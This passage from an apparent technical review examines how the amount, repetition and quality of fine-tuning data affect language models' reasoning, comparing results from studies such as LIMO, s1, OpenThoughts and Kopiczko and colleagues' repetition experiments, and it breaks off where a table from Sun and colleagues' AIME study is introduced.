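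Researchers who study fine-tuning have mostly chosen the list of skills in advance. *SkillEval* (2026) estimates how well models have mastered 100 skills and compares 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, the tuned models scored higher on 38 skills and lower on 36, so tuning did not simply add skills. The comparison does not vary the amount of training data, and the tuned models may also have had other kinds of training.

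*Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses an existing tree of mathematical skills to choose 1,000 training examples from 100,000. Fine-tuning on all 100,000 gave worse results than no fine-tuning at all, even though the full set must cover at least as many skills as any selection. Covering skills is evidently not enough if the examples harm the model in other ways. A skill tree written by people may also divide mathematics differently than a model does. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) instead looks for skills in a model's own internal representations.

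Without a way to observe the skills, researchers must infer them mainly from the shape of the curve, which other assumptions can also produce. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, a power law can come either from learning separate tasks that occur at different frequencies or from approximating a smooth pattern more closely as data points are added. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also derives power laws from models in which skills are not learned independently.

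Even if the skills exist, their rarity can slow learning in two ways. Michaud and colleagues' derivation above assumes that the training set has too few examples of a rare skill. They also consider a model that sees each example once and needs a number of updates to learn a skill that is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. The power law has the same exponent in both cases, so one cannot tell from the curve whether a model lacked examples of the rare skills or stopped training before it learned them.

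## The view that more data mostly means more training

Most experimenters train for longer when they have more data, and the extra updates might improve the model regardless of what the new examples contain. Several groups have tested this by keeping the number of updates fixed. When the examples contained long chains of thought, training many times on a small set often worked better than training once on a much larger one.

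### How long the early runs lasted

Most of the early curves cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training, because the number of epochs was the same at every dataset size. In Li and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, for example, training on the largest set took 128 times as many updates as training on the set of 7,500 examples, assuming a constant batch size.

Yuan and colleagues' results count against this view, at least for short school-level solutions. Training LLaMA-7B on all the GSM8K problems instead of an eighth of them raised its score by 19.4 points, but training longer on the eighth, to match the full set's number of updates, raised it by only 1.4. For the other six models, the longer run lowered the score. Keeping duplicates among the sampled solutions also made training much longer, yet three of the four models compared scored better without them.

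### Repeating long solutions

The results are very different with long chains of thought. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on solutions in mathematics, code and other subjects. They made nine training sets of 200 to 51,200 examples and trained for 1 to 256 epochs, with at most 51,200 updates per run. Each batch held one example, so the number of updates was the number of examples times the number of epochs. They used the learning rate that worked best for one epoch on all 51,200 examples, which should have favored that run.

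That run nevertheless came last for all three models. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the science test GPQA for runs with 51,200 updates. The last column gives the share of tokens, in a sample of training solutions, that matched Olmo3-7B's top prediction.

| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens matched, Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
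| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 75.7 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 84.1 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 92.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 98.0 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Olmo3-7B stopped improving at about the point where it had memorised its training solutions. The Qwen models peaked slightly before full memorisation and then got worse. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that developers stop adding epochs once a model has memorised the training set. But memorisation may not be what ends the improvement, because the runs with more epochs also used fewer examples, and 400 may be too few.

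The models' loss on unseen solutions rose as their test scores improved, so by the usual standard they were overfitting badly. Loss and judged scores diverged in a similar way on O'Neill and colleagues' business tasks. Their finding that fresh examples give a lower loss than repeated ones is therefore weak evidence that fresh examples give better answers.

Olmo3-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell less after many epochs on 200 examples than after one epoch on a larger set with the same number of updates. Repetition still worked better when a much weaker teacher model wrote the solutions, and even when the solutions reached wrong answers.

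### How much of the gain is learning to stop

Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one epoch, but about 89% after 32 epochs. The other answers got no credit because they reached the 30,000-token limit without finishing, even though no training solution was longer than 10,000 tokens.

Kopiczko and colleagues' appendix makes it possible to estimate how much this matters on GPQA, where Olmo3-7B answered 198 questions four times each. The model trained for one epoch finished 30.8% of its answers, and 43.0% of the finished ones were correct. With 16 epochs on 3,200 examples, it finished 98.6%, of which 40.6% were correct. Overall accuracy tripled, from 13.3% to 40.0%, while accuracy on finished answers hardly changed. (These scores are somewhat higher than the GPQA scores in the paper's main results, but the trend is the same.)

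The model trained for one epoch got 43.0% of its finished answers right. If it had finished 98.6% of its answers at that accuracy, it would have scored 42.4%, so learning to stop could account for the whole gain on GPQA. But that model probably finished the easier questions more often and would have been less accurate on the rest. The model trained for 16 epochs finished 537 more answers and got 212 more right, which is 39% of the additional finished answers. Guessing among GPQA's four options would get 25% right, so many of the extra right answers came from real ability. It is unclear from these counts whether the model already had that ability after one epoch but failed to finish, or gained it through repetition. There is no such breakdown for AIME, where guessing almost never works.

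Failure to stop may also explain why repetition raised the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, from 40.1% to 73.7% for Olmo3-7B at 32 epochs. Cobbe and colleagues saw pass@100 fall after the first few epochs on GSM8K, but their solutions were only a few lines long, so their models probably had little trouble finishing them.

### Eight passes against one

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller comparison using a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. Every run trained the model for 640 updates on long mathematics solutions with correct answers.

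| Unique examples | Epochs | Batch size | Solutions processed | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 20,000 | 48.0 | 92.9 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 20,000 | 61.7 | 94.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 160,000 | 66.0 | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 |

Eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000 on all four tests, and by almost 14 points on AIME 2024. The best run made eight passes over all 20,000, and Ren and colleagues conclude that more varied data still helps. However, that run used batches eight times as large, so it processed eight times as many solutions in about the same number of updates, and averaging over more examples makes each update less noisy. A fairer comparison would make about 64 passes over the 2,500 examples in batches of 256, which also takes about 640 updates. The best run's lead over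 eight passes on 2,500 examples was also only 4.3 points on AIME 2024, or about 1.3 of the test's 30 problems.

Repeating data does not always help, even over a few epochs. In a coding experiment in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), models trained on self-generated solutions did worse after three epochs than after one or two. These solutions were much like those the models could already write, so the models probably had less to learn from extra passes.

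### Exposure bias

Repetition also helps with much larger training sets. In the AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 experiments, scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench rose until the fifth epoch and levelled off around the sixth for both of the two largest sets. Liu and colleagues think some overfitting helps probably because of exposure bias, a mismatch between how a model trains and how people use it.

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text. When it answers a question, it continues its own text, including any mistakes, which is a well-known weakness of behavior cloning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) adds that fine-tuning treats every earlier step as correct, so a model that makes a mistake tends to build on it.

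Liu and colleagues do not explain how repetition would reduce this problem. Perhaps it makes the model more confident in each token, so that it strays less often from the kind of text it trained on. Even a small change would matter over a long solution. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of straying at each token, it has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 tokens without straying. If the chance at each token is 1 in 100,000, that rises to 90%.

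Kopiczko and colleagues found that predictions became more confident with more epochs, which fits this account, but neither group tested exposure bias directly. Long chains of thought also contain mistakes that the teacher makes and then corrects, so the student trains on some examples of recovering from errors.

The timing of the plateau also seems to depend on how often the model sees each solution rather than on the total number of updates. AceReason's largest set had nearly twice as many solutions as the next largest, for much the same questions, so each epoch brought nearly twice as many updates. If the total number of updates decided when improvement ended, the largest set should have needed only about half as many epochs, but it needed just as many. However, a learning rate that fell over the same number of epochs in both runs could produce the same pattern.

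### Why repetition might speed up learning

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found a possible mechanism in small networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks. In one task, a two-layer network takes 20 bits as input and has to predict whether six particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The first layer has to learn which bits are relevant, but the size of its updates depends on the second layer's weights, which start close to zero, so learning is slow at first. In a small random sample, inputs and answers are correlated by chance, and repeated training on these correlations makes the second layer's weights grow quickly.

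Their theorem covers a simpler task with two relevant bits out of d. The network first trains on N examples until its second layer reaches size a, and then on the full range of inputs. Up to constants, the numbers of updates in the two stages are at most

$$T_1 \lesssim \frac{a\sqrt{N}}{\eta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_2 \lesssim \frac{2}{\eta a}\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε sets how much error may remain at the end. A larger a lengthens the first stage but shortens the second. With the best choice of a, the total grows in proportion to N<sup>1/4</sup>, so starting with a set one-sixteenth the size halves the limit.

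Two experiments support this account. Training first on a small set sped up later learning even when its answers were random. Adjusting the layers' starting sizes or learning rates separately could remove most or all of the small set's advantage.

This may not apply to fine-tuning, because a pretrained model's layers have already grown and there may be no slow start to overcome. Liu, Goel and colleagues think the effect is unlikely to be visible in most ordinary text but possible in structured tasks such as formal reasoning, and they cite Kopiczko and colleagues' results as support.

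The amount of detail in a solution may also matter. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems, using either 384,000 examples once or 6,000 examples 64 times. New examples had a larger relative advantage over repeated ones when solutions combined or skipped operations than when they wrote out every operation. Training on the 6,000 examples 64 times instead of once improved results when each step combined two operations, but worsened them when solutions skipped operations. The researchers suggest that models may memorise such solutions instead of learning a general method. This might help explain why repetition helped little with GSM8K's terse solutions but a lot with long chains of thought, though the models and tests also differed.

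### A cost that appears later

Developers often train a reasoning model further for other purposes, and its reasoning can hold up less well under that training if it learned from repeated examples. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct mathematics solutions, with 140 updates each. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another saw 4,480 solutions once. The third saw the same 579 problems about eight times each, with a new solution every time. All three used a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged.

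The three models then scored about 95% on a selection of MATH problems, roughly the same as the base model when it reasoned before answering. Sheikh next trained each adapter for one epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The model that had seen repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. The third model had seen just as few problems, so the repeated text caused the drop, not the lack of variety in the questions.

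After a harsher test had cut the same model's score to 59.3%, five updates on reasoning solutions reversed nearly all of the loss. In the one-epoch test, merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss. Many models in this field learn through reasoning training that updates all their parameters. Sheikh did not test this kind of training, so the size of any loss there is unknown.

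### What new examples still add

In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B. Their scores show the effect of quadrupling the number of updates, either by adding examples or by repeating existing ones.

| Starting run | Score | Four times the examples | Four times the epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 examples, 1 epoch | 10.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
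| 3,200 examples, 2 epochs | 17.3 | 18.5 | 33.3 |
| 1,600 examples, 4 epochs | 22.1 | 24.1 | 35.5 |
| 800 examples, 8 epochs | 25.4 | 33.3 | 30.1 |

Starting from runs of one to four epochs, repeating the same examples added 13 to 16 points, while adding new examples added only 1 to 3. Starting from eight epochs, new examples added 7.9 points and repetition added 4.7. Repetition alone could therefore provide more than half of that 7.9-point gain, but the rest required new data.

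These results also show that more updates alone are not enough, since quadrupling them with new examples barely helped a model that had seen each solution only once or twice. Repetition helps explain why small sets of long solutions can do so well. The s1 and LIMO models, for example, were trained for 5 and 15 epochs, so a comparison that gives every set one or two epochs would underrate small sets like these. Repetition does not explain Li and colleagues' rising curves, because their models saw each example three times at every dataset size.

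Some of the benefit of new examples remains even when training is long enough. The larger AceReason sets produced better results although every run lasted until accuracy stopped rising, and the model trained on the largest set outperformed the one trained on the next largest at every epoch. In Guo and colleagues' equal-size comparisons, new questions also gave better results once the sets were large.

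New examples may matter most when the model lacks the skill being taught. Sheikh also trained the Qwen model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens, which it originally did correctly 0.2% of the time. Training on many solutions once each raised its success rate to 66.3%, while training repeatedly on a few solutions, for the same number of updates, raised it to 37.9%. On mathematics the model already knew, the two kinds of training had produced nearly equal scores.

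## The view that quality matters more than quantity

Repetition is one reason small sets of long solutions can work so well. Another may be that researchers chose the examples carefully. Some argue that a thousand good examples can improve a model more than a hundred thousand ordinary ones, because fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining.

### A thousand chosen examples

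In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 mathematics problems from tens of millions. They dropped those that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could solve in a few attempts, kept only those on which much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed, then balanced the topics and removed near-repeats. After they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on detailed solutions to these problems for 15 epochs, it scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH.

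Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model write the solutions. They removed badly formatted examples and failed requests, which left 51,581, and then removed questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496. From these, they repeatedly picked a random subject and then a question within it, favoring long solutions, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 subjects. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for five epochs took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when they made the model reason longer by adding "Wait" each time it was about to finish.

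When Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, AIME scores were around 30% lower on average than with their final selection of 1,000. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 gave no substantial gain over that selection. However, more than half of the added examples had failed the filters, so the second comparison shows the effect of adding weaker examples, not more of the same kind.

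Ye and colleagues compared their model, LIMO, with one trained on about 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection. The NuminaMath model scored only 6.5% on AIME and 59.2% on MATH. That is a weak baseline, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores much higher than 6.5% on AIME with no further training. NuminaMath's solutions are also short, and training on short solutions can greatly lower scores. Guha and colleagues cut the self-checking from 12,000 long solutions, which reduced their average length from about 11,600 tokens to 328. A model trained on the shortened solutions scored 5.0% on AIME 2024 and 61.8% on MATH500, compared with 34.0% and 84.0% for one trained on the full solutions. Much of LIMO's advantage may therefore come from the kind of solution rather than the choice of problems.

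Comparisons between datasets are fairer when the solutions come from the same teacher model. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples from its R1 pipeline. Guha and colleagues list scores for models trained on the s1 questions with solutions from three different teachers.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
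| s1 questions, Claude 3.7 solutions | 1,000 | 40.0 | 87.0 | 51.5 |
| s1 questions, Gemini solutions | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1 questions, R1 solutions | 1,000 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek's own set | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

A model fine-tuned on a thousand R1 solutions matched DeepSeek's model on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, the two tests on which OpenThoughts3's curve flattened early. On AIME 2024 it scored 16 points lower, a difference of about five of the 30 problems.

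Yu and colleagues conclude in their survey that "the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its scale". They cite the small datasets LIMO and s1, a study in which ten examples were enough, and work on models that handle images, where more fine-tuning data made little difference or did harm.

### What pretraining has to supply

Ye and colleagues explain their result with their LIMO hypothesis. If a model learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and the examples show how to use that knowledge in a long, orderly solution, then the number of examples needed does not depend on how hard the target problems are. They note that Llama 2's entire pretraining used 1.8 trillion tokens, while Llama 3's used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. On this account, LLaMA-2 7B needed hundreds of thousands of solutions because it still had mathematics to learn, while newer models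 mostly need to be shown how to use what they already know.

If the hypothesis is right, a small set will help a model with weaker pretraining much less. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on the s1 questions with R1 solutions, on three sets of 102,400 R1 solutions each that differed in difficulty, and on a set of about 889,000. The scores in the table are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and those for Qwen are the best reached during fine-tuning.

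| Training set | Average solution, tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| s1, 1,000 | 9,884 | 73.8 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| Easy, 102,400 | 2,253 | 73.9 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| Mixed, 102,400 | 3,673 | 74.8 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Hard, 102,400 | 8,532 | 76.2 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Full, 889,000 | 3,693 | 76.8 | 67.1 | 70.1 |

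Qwen gained 27.7 points from a thousand examples and 30.7 from the full set, while Llama gained 21.7 and 64.8. Ding and colleagues say their results refute "less is more", but the LIMO hypothesis predicts this difference if Llama learned less mathematics in pretraining.

Other differences could contribute. Llama-3.2-3B is the smaller model, and the s1 runs lasted at most 310 updates with batches of 16, while the other runs lasted up to thousands of updates with batches of 512. Ding and colleagues cut off test answers at 8,192 tokens, which is shorter than the average s1 solution, so a model that had learned to write at that length would often have been cut off before finishing. However, the hard set's solutions were nearly as long, and that set gave the best results of the three medium-sized sets.

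### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so a small set that gives a good score at first could still be a poor choice if it leaves less room to improve. To measure that room, Ding and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's scores during reinforcement learning:

$$P(x) = P_0 + \frac{A - P_0}{1 + (x/C)^{-B}}$$

Here x is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, P<sub>0</sub> is the score after fine-tuning, and A is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited computation. C is the computation needed to get halfway from P<sub>0</sub> to A, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

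For Qwen2.5-7B, the highest fitted ceilings were 77.5 for the s1 set, 78.1 for the easy set, 78.3 for the mixed set, 85.2 for the hard set and 85.7 for the full set. Ding and colleagues conclude that the amount of data determines a model's main potential and that the difficulty of the data multiplies it.

The full set also allowed a much longer fine-tuning run, but the paper's appendix lets readers compare the mixed and full sets after equal numbers of updates. The batch size was the same and the solutions had nearly the same average length, so the amount of computation was almost equal too.

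| Fine-tuning updates | Mixed set, score | Full set, score | Mixed set, fitted ceiling | Full set, fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 72.2 | 70.1 | 77.9 | 84.8 |
| 720 | 73.7 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
| 1,080 | 74.0 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| 1,440 | 74.8 | 72.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| 1,800 | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.1 | 82.0 |

At every point, the smaller set gave the better score after fine-tuning alone, which is consistent with the benefit of repetition that Kopiczko and colleagues found. The larger set always had the higher fitted ceiling, so longer fine-tuning cannot be the only reason for its advantage.

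It is less clear that scale is the reason. After 360 updates, the model training on the full set had seen about 184,000 of its solutions once each, while the model training on the smaller set had seen its 102,400 solutions almost twice each. The first model had seen less than twice as many different solutions, yet the ceilings were already 6.9 points apart. Repetition itself may leave less room for reinforcement learning to improve the model, or the two sets may differ in some other way.

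The ceilings are also unstable. The hard set's ceiling was 78.1, 85.2 and then 80.6 at three successive checkpoints. Without the middle checkpoint, its best ceiling would be 80.6, well below the full set's.

The Llama results do not depend on a fitted curve. Reinforcement learning, which lasted at most 200 steps, added 3.0 points to the model fine-tuned on the full set and between 0.9 and 1.9 points to those fine-tuned on the other sets. Most of the difference between the sets was therefore present before reinforcement learning began.

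Yu and colleagues do not mention these results when they discuss data quantity. They cite the paper for the claim that early fine-tuning checkpoints are the best place to start reinforcement learning, but the paper recommends fine-tuning until the loss on unseen solutions stops falling.

### Choices compared at equal size

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to decide how to build OpenThoughts3. For each step in making the data set, they tried several options, produced 31,600 examples with each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. The table shows some of the average scores on eight mathematics, code and science tests.

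| Choice | Option | Score | Alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Best of 27 | 38.8 | Worst of 27 | 21.6 |
| Number of code sources | 2 | 41.3 | 16 | 36.4 |
| Solutions per science question | 16 | 36.2 | 1 | 35.0 |
| Mathematics answers | Unchecked | 41.6 | Checked by a GPT model | 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 |

The source of the questions mattered most. The model averaged about 31 on the same tests before fine-tuning, so training it on 31,600 examples from the worst source made it considerably worse. No single way of producing questions was consistently best, and some simple synthetic sources did as well as questions written by people. Selecting the questions that a language model rated hardest, or those that a language model answered at greatest length, improved results by about 4% in mathematics and 6% in code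 over choosing questions at random.

Using 16 solutions per question instead of one made little difference, even though the dataset then had far fewer questions. Guo and colleagues likewise found that the number of questions mattered less in small datasets, so 31,600 examples may be too few to show the benefit of more varied questions.

One of these experiments also tested quantity. Using all 63,200 of the unchecked mathematics solutions instead of a random half raised the average only from 41.6 to 41.9, while changing the teacher raised it by 2.6. But if Guha and colleagues used their usual larger batches for the bigger set, the model trained on it had at most about half as many updates as the model trained on the smaller set.

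### What "quality" means

Researchers use "quality" for at least four properties of training data: correct answers, hard questions, solutions from a strong teacher model, and solutions that resemble what the student model would write itself. A dataset can have some of these properties and lack others.

The correctness of long training solutions matters surprisingly little. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted solutions from Qwen3-8B by whether the final answer was right, then trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on either 400 correct solutions or 400 wrong ones. The model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the model trained on correct ones. An automatic grader also judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set correct.

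Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions tend to come from harder problems, whose difficulty may make up for the errors. Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that difficulty can offset errors. A long solution with a wrong answer can also contain a lot of sound reasoning.

Correct answers may still matter for stronger student models. Guha and colleagues trained models on an earlier OpenThoughts set with and without checked answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with unchecked data (45.0 against 41.9), while the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher with checked data (64.5 against 62.1).

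In Ding and colleagues' experiments, models did better when trained on harder questions. A question counted as easy if a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved it in all four attempts, and hard if the model solved it at most once. Training on the hard set instead of the easy set raised scores by 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.3 for Llama. But the hard set's solutions were almost four times as long, so the models also had much more text to learn from. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which length mattered more than difficulty, though in s1's tests, choosing the longest solutions was not enough.

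A stronger model is not always a better teacher. QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and code, although R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. Claude 3.7 was the weakest teacher for the s1 questions, despite scoring about 76% on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning style may be one reason, as Yu and colleagues describe a study in which teachers that reasoned directly toward an answer produced better students than teachers that explored many branches.

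**Closeness to the student's own writing** could also explain QwQ's success, because QwQ and the student both belong to the Qwen family. The survey's main evidence for this property is *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). According to Yu and colleagues, *Shape of Thought* found that reasoning paraphrased by a language model, even with errors, could be better training data than reasoning written by people. Paraphrasing may change the length and level of detail as well as the style, and the survey lists this study among those whose results could have several causes. Closeness cannot be all that matters, because Yuan and colleagues' LLaMA-7B learned more from solutions pooled from four models than from its own.

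### Starting point, slope and ceiling

The claim that quality matters more than quantity can mean three things. Better examples might give a higher score at a given dataset size, increase the gain from each doubling of the data, or raise the level at which scores stop improving.

There is strong evidence that better data raises scores at a given data set size, including s1's comparison with randomly chosen examples and most of the OpenThoughts tests. Guha and colleagues also plotted scores against data set size, from 316 to 31,600 examples, for the best data set at each stage of their work. Each improvement in the data generally moved the curve upward, but scores still rose with the amount of data at every stage, so better data did not replace the need for more data in that range.

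Evidence about the slope comes mainly from experiments that change the teacher. Kopiczko and colleagues repeated their experiment on mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B, this time using solutions from a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows how the student's average score changed when they quadrupled the number of solutions.

| Epochs | Number of solutions | Qwen3-8B as teacher | Qwen3-0.6B as teacher |
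|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 to 3,200 | 25.4 to 33.3 | 11.4 to 10.4 |
| 16 | 400 to 1,600 | 26.1 to 35.5 | 20.6 to 20.8 |
| 32 | 200 to 800 | 24.5 to 30.1 | 21.6 to 20.2 |

More data raised the score by 5.6 to 9.4 points with the stronger teacher, but added almost nothing or lowered the score with the weaker one. With the weaker teacher, the best score at any number of epochs fell from 21.6 to 20.8, and the share of problems that the student solved at least once in several attempts fell further, from a peak of 54.0% to 49.5%. Training on the larger sets involved four times as many updates, so longer training on poor solutions may have caused some of the decline. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, student models also gained more from the last doubling of the data when the teacher was stronger.

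The case for a higher ceiling is the weakest, because Guo and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both estimated their ceilings by extrapolation. The measured Llama scores show only how much quality and quantity each contributed within the range tested. Replacing the mixed set with an equally large set of hard questions added 2.1 points, while replacing it with the full set, which had about the same average length, added 13.9. For each set, Ding and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues found that scores can keep rising well after that point, so the smaller sets might have done better with more epochs.

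## Whether more data adds new ability

If fine-tuning only makes existing ability reliable, more data should raise pass@1 and leave pass@k almost flat at large k, as Li and colleagues found with pass@256. If it teaches skills the model lacked, pass@k should rise at large k too. Several groups have measured pass@k after fine-tuning since 2024, but most were comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and tested only one amount of data.

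Whether an ability is rare or missing depends partly on the definition, because a language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, treat a problem as out of reach if all 256 sampled answers are wrong, which implies with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below about 1.2%. If more data raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 99%, but a single attempt still fails 98% of the time.

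### Distillation and reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built from it. One was trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 800,000 examples. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions is called distillation. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k plotted. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but the base model overtook the reinforcement-learning model as k grew.

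In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained by reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others. The scores show that the model became more reliable without gaining new ability.

| Reinforcement learning steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Fine-tuning on a strong teacher's solutions can evidently widen a model's ability, which this kind of reinforcement learning did not do. But the distilled model was trained on only one amount of data, so the comparison doesn't show whether a tenth as much would have widened its ability just as far.

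To find out what widens it, Kim and colleagues compared the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's distilled model with a model they fine-tuned from the same base. They trained their own model only on questions from the MATH training set that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, with up to four correct solutions per question from QwQ-32B. They reasoned that such data could teach a style of reasoning but no new knowledge.

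Their model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but at large k its pass@k curve met the base model's and then fell below it. DeepSeek's model stayed ahead of the base model throughout. On AIME 2025, it solved 70.0% of the 30 problems within 256 attempts, four more problems than the base model. The base model solved 56.7%, and did no better with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge.

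The experiment does not cleanly isolate the effect of knowledge. The base model solved 97.2% of the MATH training questions within 256 attempts, so filtering out the ones it could not solve removed only about 210 of 7,500. A solution to a question the model can already answer may also contain a method it has never used. DeepSeek's set was at least 27 times as large and had a different teacher and different questions. The amount of data or the amount of training could therefore also explain the result.

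If the reliability view is right and a model only needs practice at what it can already do, its own correct solutions should be good training material. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on up to eight of its own correct solutions to each training question. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the training questions, but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on the test. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from a version of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning raised test accuracy to 74.2%.

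That second teacher could not solve more problems than the student, since its pass@256 on the test was 97.0% and the student's was 97.2%, but it gave better solutions to much the same problems. Kim and colleagues argue that these solutions were absent from the base model's output. Yue and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a larger model, because the base model assigned a high probability to solutions that its reinforcement-trained version wrote, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. A flat pass@256 curve therefore does not prove that a model learned nothing new, because the model may have learned a better way to solve problems it could already solve.

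### Counting different solutions

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, sampled 256 answers per problem on three competition tests from models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and grouped answers with similar text. Distilled models had more groups of correct solutions than their base models, and kept many groups of incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of incorrect groups but also removed some correct ones. The researchers found the same pattern on HumanEval, with 128 samples per problem, and take it to mean that fine-tuning teaches strategies the base model did not have.

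The number of groups only loosely measures how many strategies a model uses. A model with five correct answers can have at most five groups, so the count tends to rise with accuracy. Long solutions can also differ more in wording, and the smaller base models could write at most 4,096 tokens while the distilled models could write 16,000. Matsutani and colleagues also note that they did not control for differences in training data.

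They repeated the test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on the s1 questions, with one solution each, and again found more groups of correct solutions. If about a thousand examples are enough to produce this variety, the variety alone cannot explain why a million examples work better than a thousand.

### Which problems yield to more data

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on varying amounts of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which they sorted by how well existing models did on them into four easy, ten medium, twelve hard and four extremely hard problems. The last two rows of the table show public models that other researchers fine-tuned from the same starting model on OpenThoughts data.

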